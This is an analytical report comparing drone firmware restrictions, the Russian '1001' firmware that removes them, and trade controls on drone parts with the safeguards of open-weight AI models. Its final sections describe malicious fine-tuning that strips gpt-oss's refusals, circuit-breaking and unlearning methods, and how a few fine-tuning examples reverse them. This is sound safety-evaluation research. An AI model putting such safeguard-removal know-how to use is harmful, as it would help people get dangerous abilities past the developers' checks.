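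### Ukraine and AeroScope

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to DJI's chief executive (letter and reply in DroneXL, 2022). He said Russian forces were using AeroScope receivers brought from Syria to aim their missiles. He asked DJI to block every drone in Ukraine that had been bought and activated abroad, and every drone bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. DJI offered instead to geofence the whole country if Ukraine formally requested it, but warned that this would affect all DJI drones "no matter who is flying them" and would miss any drone that did not go online for the update.

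That offer was of little use to Ukraine, whose own troops were directing artillery with DJI drones. Fedorov wanted DJI to restrict drones according to who was using them, but the offer would have restricted every DJI drone in a given area. DJI also said that it could not verify where users were. It could have sorted drones by country of activation without that information, but a Russian soldier could have used a drone activated elsewhere.

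DroneID put Ukrainian pilots in particular danger because anyone with a receiver could read its signals. DJI's spokesman had told journalists that the signals were encrypted. The company admitted in April 2022 that they were not, after a security researcher had repeatedly shown the claim to be false (Hollister, *DJI insisted drone-tracking AeroScope signals were encrypted*). Schiller and colleagues later built a working receiver from ordinary radio equipment. DJI conceded that it could disable AeroScope units by cancelling their certificates, but only fixed units connected to its servers, which probably excluded the ones the Russian military was using.

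DJI had also told Fedorov that nobody could turn the signal off. C4ISRNET reports that this was false, and that researchers had quietly shown in 2018 that it could be done. In May 2022 programmers released free software that stopped the broadcast without replacing the firmware, and Ukrainian units began using it. Special forces and some other units had their own alternatives.

DJI, which had suspended sales in both countries that April, tried to block the free program. Around June, according to an officer in a Ukrainian infantry brigade, drones began to arrive with firmware on which it no longer worked. Some of DJI's measures also risked exposing older drones that users had already hidden. The spokesman of another Ukrainian unit, Karlson, said that the Russians could still find its pilots and begin targeting them within five or six minutes.

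DJI could counter the workarounds, and for a time it had some success. But it was repairing a safety feature meant for airports, and in Ukraine the repairs helped whichever side was hunting the pilots. DJI discontinued AeroScope in March 2023, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. Drones already in the field kept broadcasting, and within months a Russian group was offering to stop their signals.

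### The 1001 firmware

Russian Hackers for the Front opened a Telegram channel in early July 2023 and a few weeks later presented "1001", an altered version of DJI's firmware for the Mavic 3. Both armies used this folding camera drone for reconnaissance and for directing artillery. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the fullest account in English, the new firmware switched off DroneID, which made the drone invisible to AeroScope. It also removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and it let the drone fly without satellite navigation, so that an enemy could not mislead it with false signals. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that 1001 allowed high-capacity batteries. Shakirov writes that the firmware could not be undone once installed.

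The group went on to adapt 1001 to other Mavic models, including an uncommon one with a multispectral camera, after what it described as many requests. It also added support for DJI's newer official firmware. The software had reached version 53 by July 2025.

The group did not let people download the 1001 firmware. A soldier or volunteer had to take the drone to a service centre, where staff installed the firmware from a laptop that the group had set up and supplied. These laptops, known as terminals, received new versions from the group's servers. By August 2024 the group claimed to have more than 400 service centres, most of them in the war zone. Shakirov thinks the group restricted access to keep the firmware from civilians and the Ukrainians. There were occasional reports of leaks.

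Nobody outside Russia has counted the converted drones. All the totals come from people who support the project or the war:

| Date of claim | Drones converted | Who made the claim | Average per day since the previous claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | More than 90,000 | The developers | About 250, counted from July 2023 |
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 | The developers | Too close to the previous claim to calculate |
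| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 | The developers | About 500 |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 | The network of service centres | About 560 |
| January 2026 | More than 400,000 | Russian military bloggers | About 630 |

Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, doubted the first of these figures. DroneXL, which reported his doubts, agreed that volunteers were constantly buying Mavics but saw no way to check the number. The developers' monthly average of 7,500 does not help verify it, because that average is the total divided by twelve.

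Shakirov considers the claims plausible. Five hundred drones a day across 400 centres is one or two each, so the network could have converted that many if enough Mavics reached it. Losses at the front suggest that many did. Euromaidan Press' *We hold the advantage* reports that a single Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk brought down 43 Russian reconnaissance drones in three days, though this too is a claim by one side. It is also unclear what the developers were counting. If they counted installations, a drone that came back for a newer version would be counted twice.

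The figure of 400,000 is probably not independent confirmation of the developers' claims. *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus*, from Robotics Press, took it from a post by Bendett, who was relaying Russian military bloggers. The article does not name 1001, but it counts from August 2023, about when the first version of 1001 came out. Extending the developers' own rate to January 2026 also gives a similar total, so the bloggers may have been repeating the developers' claims. CTC Sentinel's description of changes to Mavics "on an industrial scale" fits either a high or a low number. Tens of thousands of conversions seem very likely, and the 200,000 claimed for March 2025 is possible but unproven.

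### The attack on the servers

In July 2025 attackers broke into the servers that distributed the 1001 firmware, put a false message on the terminals and then shut the servers down. The developers checked the versions installed during the previous week and said that the attackers had not altered the firmware. But they could not rule out that the attackers still had access to the terminals, so they told hundreds of service centres to disconnect them, and the centres could not convert drones without a working terminal.

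The converters had centralised distribution to keep control of the firmware, so anyone who reached one group's servers could interrupt conversions across the whole network. DJI's updates had never done that. A sufficiently secure server might have prevented the attack. Letting everyone download the file would have removed the dependence on those servers, but it would also have given the Ukrainians a copy.

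Nobody claimed responsibility at the time. Shakirov thinks it is reasonable to suspect Ukrainian military intelligence, because in February 2024 the agency and a group of volunteer hackers had claimed an attack on another Russian drone-software project. Shakirov says only that the earlier attack stopped users from updating their controllers, but Kyiv Post, apparently describing the same operation, reported that the Russian military lost access to its drones.

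Shakirov estimates that the July attack delayed 500 to 560 conversions for each day of the pause. The estimate is based on the developers' own totals, so it is no more reliable than those totals. There were also other ways to alter a Mavic, and drones that had already been converted kept flying because they did not need the server. Such an attack can therefore delay an army without disarming it. The Record described the extent of the July attack's impact as unclear.

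### Firmware and safeguards compared

Removing a model's safeguards resembles converting a Mavic in that skilled people do the hard part once, and others then need hardly any skill to use the result. The 1001 developers had to get past DJI's protections on each model of drone and then keep up with DJI's changes, but a soldier only has to hand over a drone at a counter. With an open-weight model, the hard part is fine-tuning away its refusals without damaging its other abilities. A criminal can then download the modified model. A restriction therefore has to hold against the most capable person who is willing to share the result, even if most users could not break it themselves.

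Altered models spread more easily than altered drones. Someone had to convert each Mavic at a service centre, using a terminal. An altered model only has to be downloaded, and anyone who has it can pass it on. People who strip safeguards from models often publish the result because they want others to use it, whereas the 1001 group was fighting a war and wanted to keep its work from the enemy. A raid like the one in July 2025 would have much less effect on a popular altered model, because copies would remain on thousands of private machines.

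DJI's firmware is also an imperfect comparison for open weights because DJI tried to lock it. Schiller and colleagues report that DJI encrypts and signs its firmware so that a drone can check whether an update is genuine. They still found 16 flaws in the drones and controllers they tested. Some of the flaws let an attacker take control of the device, which is a first step towards disabling its restrictions. DJI fixed all of them. An open-weight developer has no such lock to fix, because it publishes the weights so that people can change them.

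The small racing drones that both armies turn into guided missiles are a closer parallel to released AI models. Most of them run open-source programs, which anyone may read and alter. The standard versions keep to the radio frequencies that peacetime rules allow, and they stop the motors if the drone loses contact with its pilot. A Swedish master sergeant, writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, describes a Russian group that removed both restrictions to make the drones harder to jam. The group released new versions every month or even every two weeks, evidently with advice from the front. One change left pilots unable to switch off a drone's motors once they had armed it, and some people were injured. The sergeant counted at least 25 Russian builds of such software, about four of which received regular updates in 2025. If one group had lost its servers, the others would have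 kept working, and no manufacturer could have tried to stop them.

DJI's restrictions also hindered armies more than a language model's safeguards do. DroneID could get a pilot killed, and no-fly zones and height limits interfered with ordinary reconnaissance, so soldiers had strong reasons to remove them. A language model's safeguards hardly affect translation or supply planning. For some military uses, even DJI's restrictions were irrelevant. Hambling writes that the typical bomb-dropping Mavic is an unmodified drone with a harness strapped to it, and DJI's software could not distinguish a grenade from a harmless load such as fishing bait.

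The comparison between drones and AI models fails most clearly over repairs. DJI could send a fix to drones it had already sold, and on the Spark it could make the fix compulsory. These updates could not restore the restrictions on a Mavic running the 1001 firmware. But when a drone was lost or wore out at the front, its replacement came with DJI's newest firmware, and somebody had to convert that too. This is probably one reason why 1001 went through so many versions. A publisher of model weights cannot make users accept a fix, and its old models do not wear out or get destroyed. It can put stronger safeguards in its next model, but these will affect only users who need the latest abilities.

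## Trade controls on drones and weapon components

DJI's software restrictions worked only until someone removed them. Trade controls apply earlier, when a dealer can refuse an order or a customs officer can seize a shipment. Governments and companies have used them to try to keep drones and electronic parts from the Islamic State, Russia and North Korea. The buyers usually found another route, but some of those routes were slower, more expensive or led to worse parts. Counting the foreign parts in a wrecked missile does not measure these delays, added costs or losses in quality.

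### The Islamic State's suppliers

The Islamic State got its drones and the parts to modify them from ordinary retailers. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) documents purchases from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Nine of the companies, in the United States and Canada, appear in evidence from an American terrorism trial. Investigators found the other seven, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, by tracing drones recovered in the field. No company appears in both sets of evidence. This suggests that the group had more suppliers than anyone has identified, but it may mean little because the two sets cover somewhat different goods.

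The trial evidence concerns two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Sujan and Ataul Sobuj, who used IBACS, a group of small IT companies with offices in Wales and Dhaka, as a front. Between October 2014 and August 2015, Sujan ordered drone antennas, a miniature turbine for model aircraft and devices for detecting GPS trackers. He used names such as "Peter Soren" and usually paid through PayPal. Several sellers shipped directly to Sanliurfa, a Turkish town an hour's drive from a Syrian border town that the Islamic State then held. On 24 March 2015, he placed the same $1,376 order with one company twelve times for delivery to Sanliurfa. Rassler notes that the purchases appear to have been legal.

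Two orders failed. One seller cancelled an order for ten tracker detectors because of a routine rule that it would ship only to the address on the buyer's PayPal account, which was the IBACS office in Britain. In July 2015 Turkish authorities detained ten test kits for rocket flight computers and later returned them to the company that had sent them.

Arrests disrupted the network but did not end it. A drone strike killed Sujan in Syria in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates within days. According to Spanish police, Sobuj then rebuilt the business in Spain under a new name, with the same suppliers, and sent drones to Syria until police in three countries arrested him and others in September 2017. The group's bombing campaign peaked between the two rounds of arrests, at 60 to more than 100 attacks a month in the spring of 2017. By that September,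 there were only seven reported sightings of its drones in a month. But the group had lost Mosul by then, and American forces had been attacking its drone engineers and workshops, so the arrests probably contributed little to the decline.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, used the serial numbers of nine recovered drones to trace the businesses that had sold them. Activation records also helped, because makers such as DJI require owners to log in before a first flight. One drone left an Indian website's stock in August 2016, was active under a British location by November, and turned up soon afterwards in Tal Afar in Iraq. The British location may be false, since software can disguise where a user is. CAR also found that the group returned to some retailers over long periods. This gave the authorities leads, but only after the drones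 had reached the front.

### After DJI stopped selling to Russia

DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, two months after the full-scale invasion. Woods (2023), in *Russia's Quadcopter Express*, examined trade data and found that small Russian firms with no record of importing drones then began importing them on a large scale. One small Moscow company imported almost a million dollars' worth of goods, most of which were not under export control. The drones came through Hong Kong, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, where a single supplier sent more than $2.9 million of DJI products to Russia. One Russian company seems to have bought from a DJI affiliate for much of 2022.

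Most of this trade was lawful. DJI's suspension was company policy, so it did not bind a shop in Dubai that already owned the drones. Kazakhstan belongs to a customs union with Russia, which makes it hard to stop uncontrolled goods at their shared border. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, reports that the US Treasury sanctioned one Dubai reseller, Aeromotus, in April 2023. Other resellers could take over its customers.

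Official trade figures probably include only part of the drones and drone parts that China ships to Russia. A US intelligence report, described by Egypt Independent, used Russian customs data to put these shipments at more than $12 million by March 2023. At about $2,000 each, $12 million would buy 6,000 drones. The developers of the 1001 firmware later claimed to convert about 250 drones a day, a rate that would use up 6,000 in 24 days. Their claim is unverified and covers a later period, but the difference is too large for the customs figure to be a reliable measure of what the army received.

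Ukraine also depended on resellers, and the two armies bid against each other. A Ukrainian drone specialist told Tollast that an attempted purchase through a third country in late 2022 ended in a bidding war, which Ukraine lost. DJI's suspension may have made each drone more expensive by adding a middleman. Woods's data do not show how much the middlemen charged.

### China's export controls

Unlike DJI, the Chinese government could make unlicensed exports illegal whoever owned the goods. Its first controls on drones of this kind took effect on 1 September 2023. Announcement No. 27 of 2023 requires an export licence for drone engines with a continuous power above 16 kilowatts, and for infrared cameras, radar and target-marking lasers that exceed set specifications. A folding camera drone hovers on a few hundred watts at most, so the engine rule was aimed at much larger aircraft. JURIST's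 *China heightens drone export regulations amid global concerns* (2023) adds that the rules also covered radio equipment and anti-drone systems, and put some consumer drones under a temporary control for two years.

China revised the list a year later. According to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024), the ministry added high-precision inertial sensors, which track a drone's movement without satellite signals. It also lifted the temporary control on consumer drones, halfway through its planned term. JURIST reported that the 2023 rules had already banned exporting unlisted civilian drones for military use. The revision kept this catch-all, which also covers terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It applies only when the exporter knows, or should know, about the forbidden use. This makes it much narrower than the ban Fortune (2024) described,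 on unregulated drones that "can be used for military purposes", which would have stopped nearly all exports.

That wording matters because the quadcopters both armies used most are not on the list. Yicai Global's *China to Tighten Drone Export Controls* reported that DJI's Mavic 3, Air 3 and Mini 3 all fell below the new thresholds. Control of these drones therefore depended on what the exporter knew about the customer, and an exporter selling to a trading company in Hong Kong could easily know very little.

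Tollast's main finding is that China tightened its trade controls on Ukraine while supplies to Russia grew. Chinese companies reportedly restricted sales to Ukraine under pressure from Chinese authorities, and China began to limit or closely examine Ukraine's purchases of the magnets used in drone motors. Suppliers of fibre-optic cable, which makes drones immune to jamming, accepted Ukrainian offers and then sold to Russian buyers who bid more. Meanwhile, Russian firms began assembling Chinese designs in Russia.

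Tollast writes that China shipped $14.5 million of drones directly to Russia in the first half of 2024, 72 times the value of its direct sales to Ukraine. But he cites a New York Times article from September 2023, so the figures probably describe the first half of 2023, before the controls existed. They also leave out sales through resellers, who supplied much of what Ukraine bought. The finding that Chinese supply favoured Russia is well supported by the other evidence, but the ratio of 72 is a poor measure of the difference and even weaker evidence that the controls caused it.

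A licensing system makes such a tilt possible because officials decide case by case, so they can approve one buyer in a week and leave another waiting under the same rule. China has since used this method openly against the United States. In June 2026 it put ten American organisations, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, on its export control list (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). In August it ordered strict case-by-case review of all listed drone items going to the United States. McNabb, in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains* (2026), thinks slower deliveries are more likely than shortages.

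China's latest export controls could finally affect Russia. Since 18 November 2026, according to BlackSeaNews, they have covered some of the parts used in Russian attack drones, including jet engines, autopilots and radio modules. *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that Ukraine welcomed the rules. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner says they cover engines for the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. *Licensed, not banned* (Vivdych, 2026) stresses that Chinese exporters can still apply for a licence to sell the parts to Russia. The effect on Russia will depend on how many applications China refuses, and it is too early to judge that because the rules are less than three weeks old.

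There is some reason for doubt. In September, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *China says it didn't start the war* that a Chinese state-owned firm had shipped 46 tons of carbon fibre to a sanctioned Russian drone factory, allegedly enough for 1,300 attack drones. That is a little over two months' production of Geran drones at Russia's 2024 rate.

### How a part reaches a weapon

Many weapons contain hundreds of cheap electronic parts that have no military purpose of their own. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, draws on records of more than 12,000 such parts kept by Conflict Armament Research (CAR). CAR's investigators photograph the markings on a part, ask the manufacturer where it sent that batch, and then ask each later owner the same question until they no longer get an answer.

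In one supply chain, a European company's parts ended up in North Korean ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine in 2024. The company had legally exported several consignments to a distributor in Hong Kong, including one in 2017 and another in 2021. Distributors buy in bulk from many manufacturers and sell to many customers, so the company had no reason to find the orders unusual. It also had little control over what happened to the parts after the sale.

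The goods then passed to companies in mainland China. The records list three Chinese wholesalers as both the customers and the end users. That should have been questioned, since wholesalers buy goods to resell them. One of the three had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009, and North Korea's then leader, Kim Jong Il, had reportedly visited it. Another appeared in the records for missiles that struck months apart. The parts reached a North Korean missile factory, but CAR has no document showing how they got there from the wholesalers.

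The customer was falsely labeled in this chain, but exporters can also mislabel the goods. In June 2026 a Chinese optics company disclosed that customs investigators had placed its chairman under compulsory measures. Morgan Lewis' *Recent China export control actions signal active enforcement for rare earths* (2026) describes the allegation that the company had declared lenses containing germanium, a controlled metal useful in thermal cameras, as ordinary glass. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* lists other methods that Chinese regulators now ask the public to report in the minerals trade, such as altering a product's structure, taking it apart and sending the pieces separately, or routing it through a third country.

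Some buyers relabel products after delivery. Tollast describes a racing drone that the Russian arms maker Almaz-Antey announced as its own in 2022. It was widely believed to be a Chinese model with extra waterproofing, and the control unit still carried the Shenzhen manufacturer's brand.

In 2026, Chinese customs tried to make it harder to describe drone exports falsely. MLex's *China customs administration issues drone-export declaration requirements* (2026) reports that drone exporters must disclose whether their goods are controlled and supply technical details, even for products that only resemble controlled ones. *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US* reports that since 30 June they have also had to state the purpose of the goods and give full details of the recipient. These rules should help customs officers catch a mislabelled engine, but would not have helped them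 catch the wholesalers, whose names and addresses were real.

No one in such a chain needs to know all of it. The manufacturer can often recognise a suspicious pattern of orders but cannot see who the distributor's customers are, and the distributor cannot see the manufacturer's records. Hayes gives an example of how information gets lost. The United Kingdom controls many civil aircraft parts only when they are going to Iran. Companies that never sell to Iran often don't record the control, so a later buyer may export the part there and plausibly claim not to have known about it.

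After 2022, Russia adapted mostly by changing distributors. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, stopped buying from Europe immediately after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China. JSC Morion, whose oscillators are in several Russian missiles, came under American sanctions in October 2024 and European sanctions in February 2025. It kept importing Western and Asian goods through a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned but the EU had not.

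The tracing did reveal a possible chokepoint. CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests between February 2022 and April 2025. Many of the supply chains it traced led to the same handful of large distributors, even for different parts from different makers, and a government could supervise that few companies. But many of the distributors are in places that do not apply the sanctions, and Hong Kong lets people register a company without a physical office or a resident owner, so a blocked dealer can return under another name.

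### Cost, delay, quality and volume

CAR identified the makers of more than 1,400 parts in a sample of 20 Shahed-type drones, and all but 15 of those parts were foreign. Many people conclude from findings like this that the controls failed. Others usually reply that nobody expected the controls to stop everything, and that they are meant to make weapons more expensive, slower to build or less effective. Hayes describes the Common High Priority List this way. Western governments and Japan drew up this list of goods at risk of diversion to Russia to make sellers more careful.

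The reply is reasonable, but it sets too low a standard if any added cost counts as success. It needs estimates of how much cost the controls add, and few good ones exist.

The clearest prices are for doing without Chinese suppliers altogether. Tollast collected them from retailers, published studies and interviews:

| Item | Chinese price | Non-Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Flight and speed controllers for a small attack drone, 2025 | About $70 | About $180 |
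| Quadcopter with a thermal camera, 2022 | About $5,000 | $14,800 |
| Magnets for drone motors | Not given | About ten times as much |
| Video transmission chips | Not given | Up to ten times as much |

The comparisons are rough because the $14,800 quadcopter was built to military standards and the $5,000 one was not, and because the figure for magnets comes from a single expert. The comparisons also measure the price of a substitute, not the price increase that a control causes. If a smuggler can deliver a $70 controller for $100, the buyer pays $30 extra and has no need for the substitute. A control can't make buyers pay more than the substitute's price, and they pay that much only when smuggling becomes very difficult.

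Prices of drone components rose for a time, and Tollast cites reports that some had tripled by early 2024. China's controls were a few months old by then, but two armies were also buying the same parts as fast as they could, and no study has separated the two causes. Small attack drones remained affordable, with some still costing less than $500.

The delay that sanctions cause is harder to estimate. CAR compares a part's date of manufacture with the date when investigators recovered the weapon. In one Shahed the gap was about three months, which Hayes treats as evidence of a very fast supply network. But a Chinese company made the part, so it may not have been subject to Western controls. Iran could evidently buy quickly in China. Measuring the delay from sanctions would require the same dates for many Western parts from before and after 2022, which the study does not provide.

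The best evidence that sanctions changed a weapon comes from a Kh-69 cruise missile that Russia built a few months before Ukrainian forces recovered it in August 2024. Russian parts made up 29 per cent of its components made in 2021, 90 per cent of those made in 2023 and 94 per cent of those made in 2024. Russia seems to have been replacing foreign parts with its own, which requires money and engineering time. Faster delivery may explain some of the rise, because Russian parts can reach a Russian factory sooner than foreign ones, so the newest parts in any missile will tend to be Russian. This should matter less for the 2023 parts, which had months to arrive. The evidence also comes from only one missile, and nobody has shown that it performed any worse.

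In May 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the Senate that Russia was taking parts from dishwashers and refrigerators for its weapons. Politicians repeated this widely, but CAR's inspections have found nothing that directly supports it. CAR did confirm that some of the parts it inspected were counterfeit, by checking with the companies whose brands were on them. Anyone who buys through strangers runs this risk, though CAR did not measure how often the counterfeits failed. The loss of quality is easier to see on the Ukrainian side. A thermal camera that Ukraine makes to avoid Chinese suppliers has less than a sixth of the pixels of a good military one, although its sensitivity partly makes up for that.

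The number of drones kept rising while the controls were in place. The Russian and Ukrainian armies together used tens of thousands a month in 2022 and hundreds of thousands a month in 2024. Ukraine assembled about 600,000 small attack drones in 2023 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. The numbers might have been higher without controls, but the controls clearly did not make small drones scarce. There is some evidence for the argument that controls are worthwhile because they add cost and delay in the case of cruise missiles, but little in the case of cheap drones.

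### Where controls had an effect

Controls have worked best on goods with few makers. Hayes thinks the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to restrict missiles, large drones and their main components, has been largely effective for the small set of items it covers. Few companies make those items, and each sale is large enough to examine. The regime does almost nothing to restrict the ordinary electronics in a Shahed drone, because very few of them meet its thresholds. Most of these parts are on the Common High Priority List, but many of the simpler items on that list come from countries that do not apply it.

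China is the strongest example of a country that controls the supply of drone parts and materials. It produces around 90 per cent of the world's neodymium, the metal in the magnets of drone motors, and dominates the supply of germanium. One of Tollast's interviewees had spoken to a North American maker of thermal cameras that was having serious trouble getting germanium. In December 2024 China withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio. Western governments have never had this kind of control over the supply of parts for Russian drones, because Russia could buy most of them in China.

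A lack of substitutes is usually temporary. Fulco reports in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components in 2022 and has since reduced that reliance drastically. It still needs China for some parts that are hard to replace at the same scale and cost, and by August 2026 it had obtained an EU exemption to buy them, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026). Russia has similarly reduced its reliance on foreign power transistors, and 30 of the 39 in the Kh-69 missile's computer and thermal camera were Russian. A control on a scarce part delays the other side by a few years but also gives it a reason to build its own factory.

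Traceable goods are easier to police. CAR could trace nine drones to their sellers because each had a serial number. A European manufacturer told CAR that it mass-produces its relays without serial numbers and loses track of them once its distributors resell them, especially online. Investigators can trace a batch of such parts but often can't trace an individual part.

Trade controls also need the cooperation of the countries that goods pass through. Turkey stopped the rocket kits on their way to Sanliurfa, and police in several countries acted together against the IBACS network. The United States has put heavy pressure on Kazakhstan to stop dual-use goods from reaching Russia, but Woods notes that full compliance would mean halting almost all of Kazakhstan's foreign trade. A transit state is much more likely to help when the buyer is a terrorist group than when it is a large neighbour.

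Hayes would add a broader end-use control, requiring exporters to get a licence for any item, listed or not, if there was reason to suspect a forbidden use. This would cover the cheap electronics that the lists miss. Hayes acknowledges that the control would not apply to anything made outside the countries that adopted it. It would also still require the seller to know something about the buyer.

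Open-weight models meet only one of the conditions under which these controls had an effect. Few companies make the best models, so a government could supervise the makers. But a user who cannot get one model can choose another of similar ability, the files carry no serial numbers, and a download doesn't stop in a transit country where someone could inspect it. The argument that controls at least raise costs and cause delays is also weaker for models, since a buyer would pay a smuggler's markup only once. AI chips are more like missile parts in all these respects, but people still smuggle the chips.

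## Testing and hardening a model before release

A developer has full control of a model only until it publishes the weights, so it has to find and fix any problems before then. It can retrain the model for harmful uses to see how dangerous it becomes. It can also train the model to resist such retraining, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. If the results are bad, it can decide not to publish. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from work on biological weapons.

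### Fine-tuning one's own model for harm

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often a new model refuses harmful requests. That rate applies only to the published version, which users can change the same day. OpenAI went further before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

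The team assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, suitable data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests cut its refusals to almost zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, the team also trained the model on biology exercises and on using a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

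The team then compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, and in biology also with open-weight models from China:

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
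| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Break-ins to simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below the High level in its safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High either. The margin may have been small. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the threshold and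 says it outscored human experts on three of four biology tests.

The best argument for testing a modified model comes from the test that required long answers about biological threats. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused every question, so testing only that version would not have revealed the model's capabilities. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20 per cent.

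In hacking, the extra training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not. This result is now a badly outdated guide to open models in general, since by September 2026 Zhipu's latest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own.

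The study may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss. The team used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real task. But the study made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open models than it was, because the team did not fine-tune those models for harm.

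METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of those. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders who read the scores cannot tell which score would have stopped the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text before publication.

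OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider an attacker with more resources, or a biology company that retrained the model heavily for its own work and then published the result. This is a serious omission because if one well-funded laboratory improves an open model's ability in biology and shares the weights, a malicious user can start from the improved model, much as soldiers relied on the specialists behind the 1001 drone firmware.

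### Tests of later models

In a survey of the field published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. At least one developer has since done so. The American company Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July under a licence that allows almost any use, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The model has about a trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

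In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines reports fine-tuning versions of Inkling and a smaller related model to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. The company found that they gave no new help and performed about as well as existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous weapons and hacking abilities. The paper gives no scores, and it describes training the models to comply but not the further training in biology and hacking that OpenAI tried, so it is probably weaker evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

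The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with human participants as well as the usual automated tests. In the trial, Beam gave people no more help with harmful biology than a comparable open model did. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, Beam answered 62.4 per cent correctly, against 78.2 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 77 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Beam looks safe by comparison partly because anyone can already download models that score higher.

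Testers need access to a model's weights to run worst-case tests. AISI recommends giving outside auditors that access, because they cannot learn what a modified version would do by questioning the original. A developer that gets a bad result still has to withhold the model or make it safer, and users can undo most safety measures.

### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Ordinary safety training teaches a model when to refuse but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights, so a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that do more than teach refusal.

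One such method is circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses as a benchmark for its own approach. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which hold the results of its processing so far. Let h be the original model's activations for some text and h′ those of the retrained model. On harmless text, training keeps h′ as close to h as possible. On dangerous text, it pushes h′ to be orthogonal to h, meaning that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. The later layers learned to work with h and can do little with h′, so the model's answers on the dangerous subject become incoherent.

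Other methods simulate an attack during training. A program fine-tunes the model slightly towards harm, or disturbs its activations so that it gives harmful answers, and then adjusts the weights so that the same attack works less well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the general aim as making a safeguard's removal require work closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the guide jointly with Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Researchers call the method unlearning when it targets the model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses.

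Unlearning has a poor record so far. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which as few as ten examples, unrelated to the dangerous subject, were enough. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so unlearning must have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

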